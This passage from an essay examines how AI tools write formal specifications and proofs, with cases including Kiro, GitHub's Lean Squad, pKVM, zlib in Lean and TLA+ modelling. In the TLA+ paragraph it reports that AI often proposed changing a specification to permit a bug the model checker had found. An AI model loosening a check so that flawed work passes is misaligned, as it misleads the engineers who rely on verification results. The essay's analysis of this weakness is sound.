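The solver can also find contradictions. Suppose an online shop must fulfil every submitted order if the item is in stock, but must never fulfil a cancelled and refunded order. The rules conflict if a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order. But if the shop's software already prevents this, the conflict can't happen, and asking the user about it wastes their time. Kiro's team calls such knowledge, which the requirements leave unstated, the "dark matter" of requirements, and says that handling it is where their method most needs to improve.

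Kiro reports no figures on how often users choose the right answer or how many errors remain. It says only the user can know whether a specification is right, but it also lets users hand the questions to an AI model. A user in a hurry could therefore approve a specification that no person has thought about.

Even a good specification in Kiro doesn't normally lead to a proof. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* explains that the tool turns requirements into properties and tests the code against them, as Cedar's team did with some of its Rust code.

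### Lean Squad and other automatic specifications

GitHub has tried removing people from the process almost entirely. *Lean Squad* (Syme 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the workflow's usefulness than the number of theorems, since agents that choose their own theorems could prove many that nobody needs.

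Researchers working on Android's pKVM, a hypervisor that keeps virtual machines on the same device separate, gave their agent more to start from. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes how the agent, based on OpenAI's Codex, wrote and refined specifications in C using a framework that people had built earlier. The work uncovered four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory.

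Pant (2026), who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, recommends in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." The human may write the specification in Lean or have AI translate it from English, but has to check what it means before the AI goes any further.

One of his examples shows how much there is to check. In about a week, AI converted the zlib compression library to Lean and proved, in 32,000 lines, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1 GiB, a limit missing from that English description. A program that returned its input unchanged at both stages would also fit the description, so anyone who wants smaller files has to specify that too.

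Checking definitions can take a lot of expertise. In Galois' 2025 account *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert had Claude Code formalise one of his old research papers in Lean. He trusted the theorems but said the definitions would need a careful audit. He put them at more than 60% of the code, though his line counts suggest closer to half. Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and then relied on them. He needed his experience to untangle these errors, and thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. AI models are much better now, so his comment about speed is out of date, but the definitions would still need an audit.

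### What engineers learn by writing the model

Another objection is that engineers benefit from writing a specification themselves. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that a precise design helps eliminate "plausible hand-waving" because its author has to think more clearly. Brooker and Desai made a similar point about protocols such as Aurora's. If AI writes the model, the engineer may receive a list of bugs without the insight that comes from writing it. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes a meeting where software practitioners discussed a related worry, that using AI may leave people with less understanding of the systems they create.

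Specula's results show that writing a model still exposes mistakes when AI does it, so part of the benefit remains. Its agents found 49 of the 249 bugs while reading the code and writing the model, before they ran the model checker. But an engineer who reads the resulting bug reports won't necessarily understand the system well enough to design its next feature.

Davis describes what the engineer might miss. When he writes TLA+, he develops the invariants and the model together and uses each to improve the other. He also noticed that SysMoBench's detailed briefs already specified which actions to model and what to leave out. He thought that anyone who had made those decisions would have done most of the work.

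That suggests engineers could reasonably choose what to model and which properties matter, and have AI write the TLA+. Wayne's experience, described in Computer Things, supports this. He found AI good at translating a precisely described property into TLA+, but less reliable when the model checker found a bug. If two processes interfered with each other, the AI often suggested changing the specification to allow the interference. An engineer who had worked through the design would probably recognise that as a mistake.

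The summary of SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026) says that AI moves engineers' work towards defining problems and designing systems. Whether engineers keep the insight they gained from writing formal specifications depends on how precisely they do this work, since a loose description in English can let them skip details that a formal specification forced them to work out.

The evidence for this objection is mostly engineers' own testimony, but I find no reason in the cases to dismiss it for new designs.

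 It matters much less for memory safety, where an engineer learns little from writing the hundredth harness.

### Which practices work on new code

AI often changes software that already exists, and the old version can then supply many of the expected answers. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes how the tool uses the old version when it fixes a bug. Kiro and the user first define the condition that triggers the bug. The new code must behave correctly when that condition holds and exactly as before when it doesn't, and Kiro tests both requirements. This method also preserves any old bug that nobody has noticed, as does the authorization team's comparison with its old engine.

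Entirely new software has no old version, and some of the earlier practices depend on one:

| Practice | Earlier example | On entirely new software |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a design before coding | RingMaster | Works as before |
| Proving properties of the specification | Cedar | Works if people choose useful properties |
| Translating a published standard | Encryption libraries | Works where a standard exists |
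| Comparing code with a reference model | ShardStore, Cedar | Works if the two don't share mistakes |
| Comparing logs with a design model | CCF | Works, and AI can add the logging from the start |
| Comparing answers with an older system | Authorization engine | Not possible |
| Turning existing tests into theorems | Claude's library proofs | Not possible until someone writes the tests |

If an AI writes both the reference model and the production code from the same vague request, both may contain the same misreading, and millions of random tests comparing them will not reveal it. A person should therefore write the reference model, or check its behaviour on examples, before the AI writes the production code.

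General rules are the easiest to extend to large amounts of new code, because a rule written once can apply to any number of programs. Cook describes an analysis that Amazon's security team runs across whole services, with rules such as "credentials are never logged". Such rules can exclude some of the worst things a program might do, though they can't define what a particular program is for.

The rules specific to a program are harder to check without an older system. The authorization team would not have known that milliseconds mattered if the old engine had not used them. Without an old engine, someone could prevent the mistake if they thought to ask the owner whether a request that arrives a fraction of a second after a deadline should succeed.
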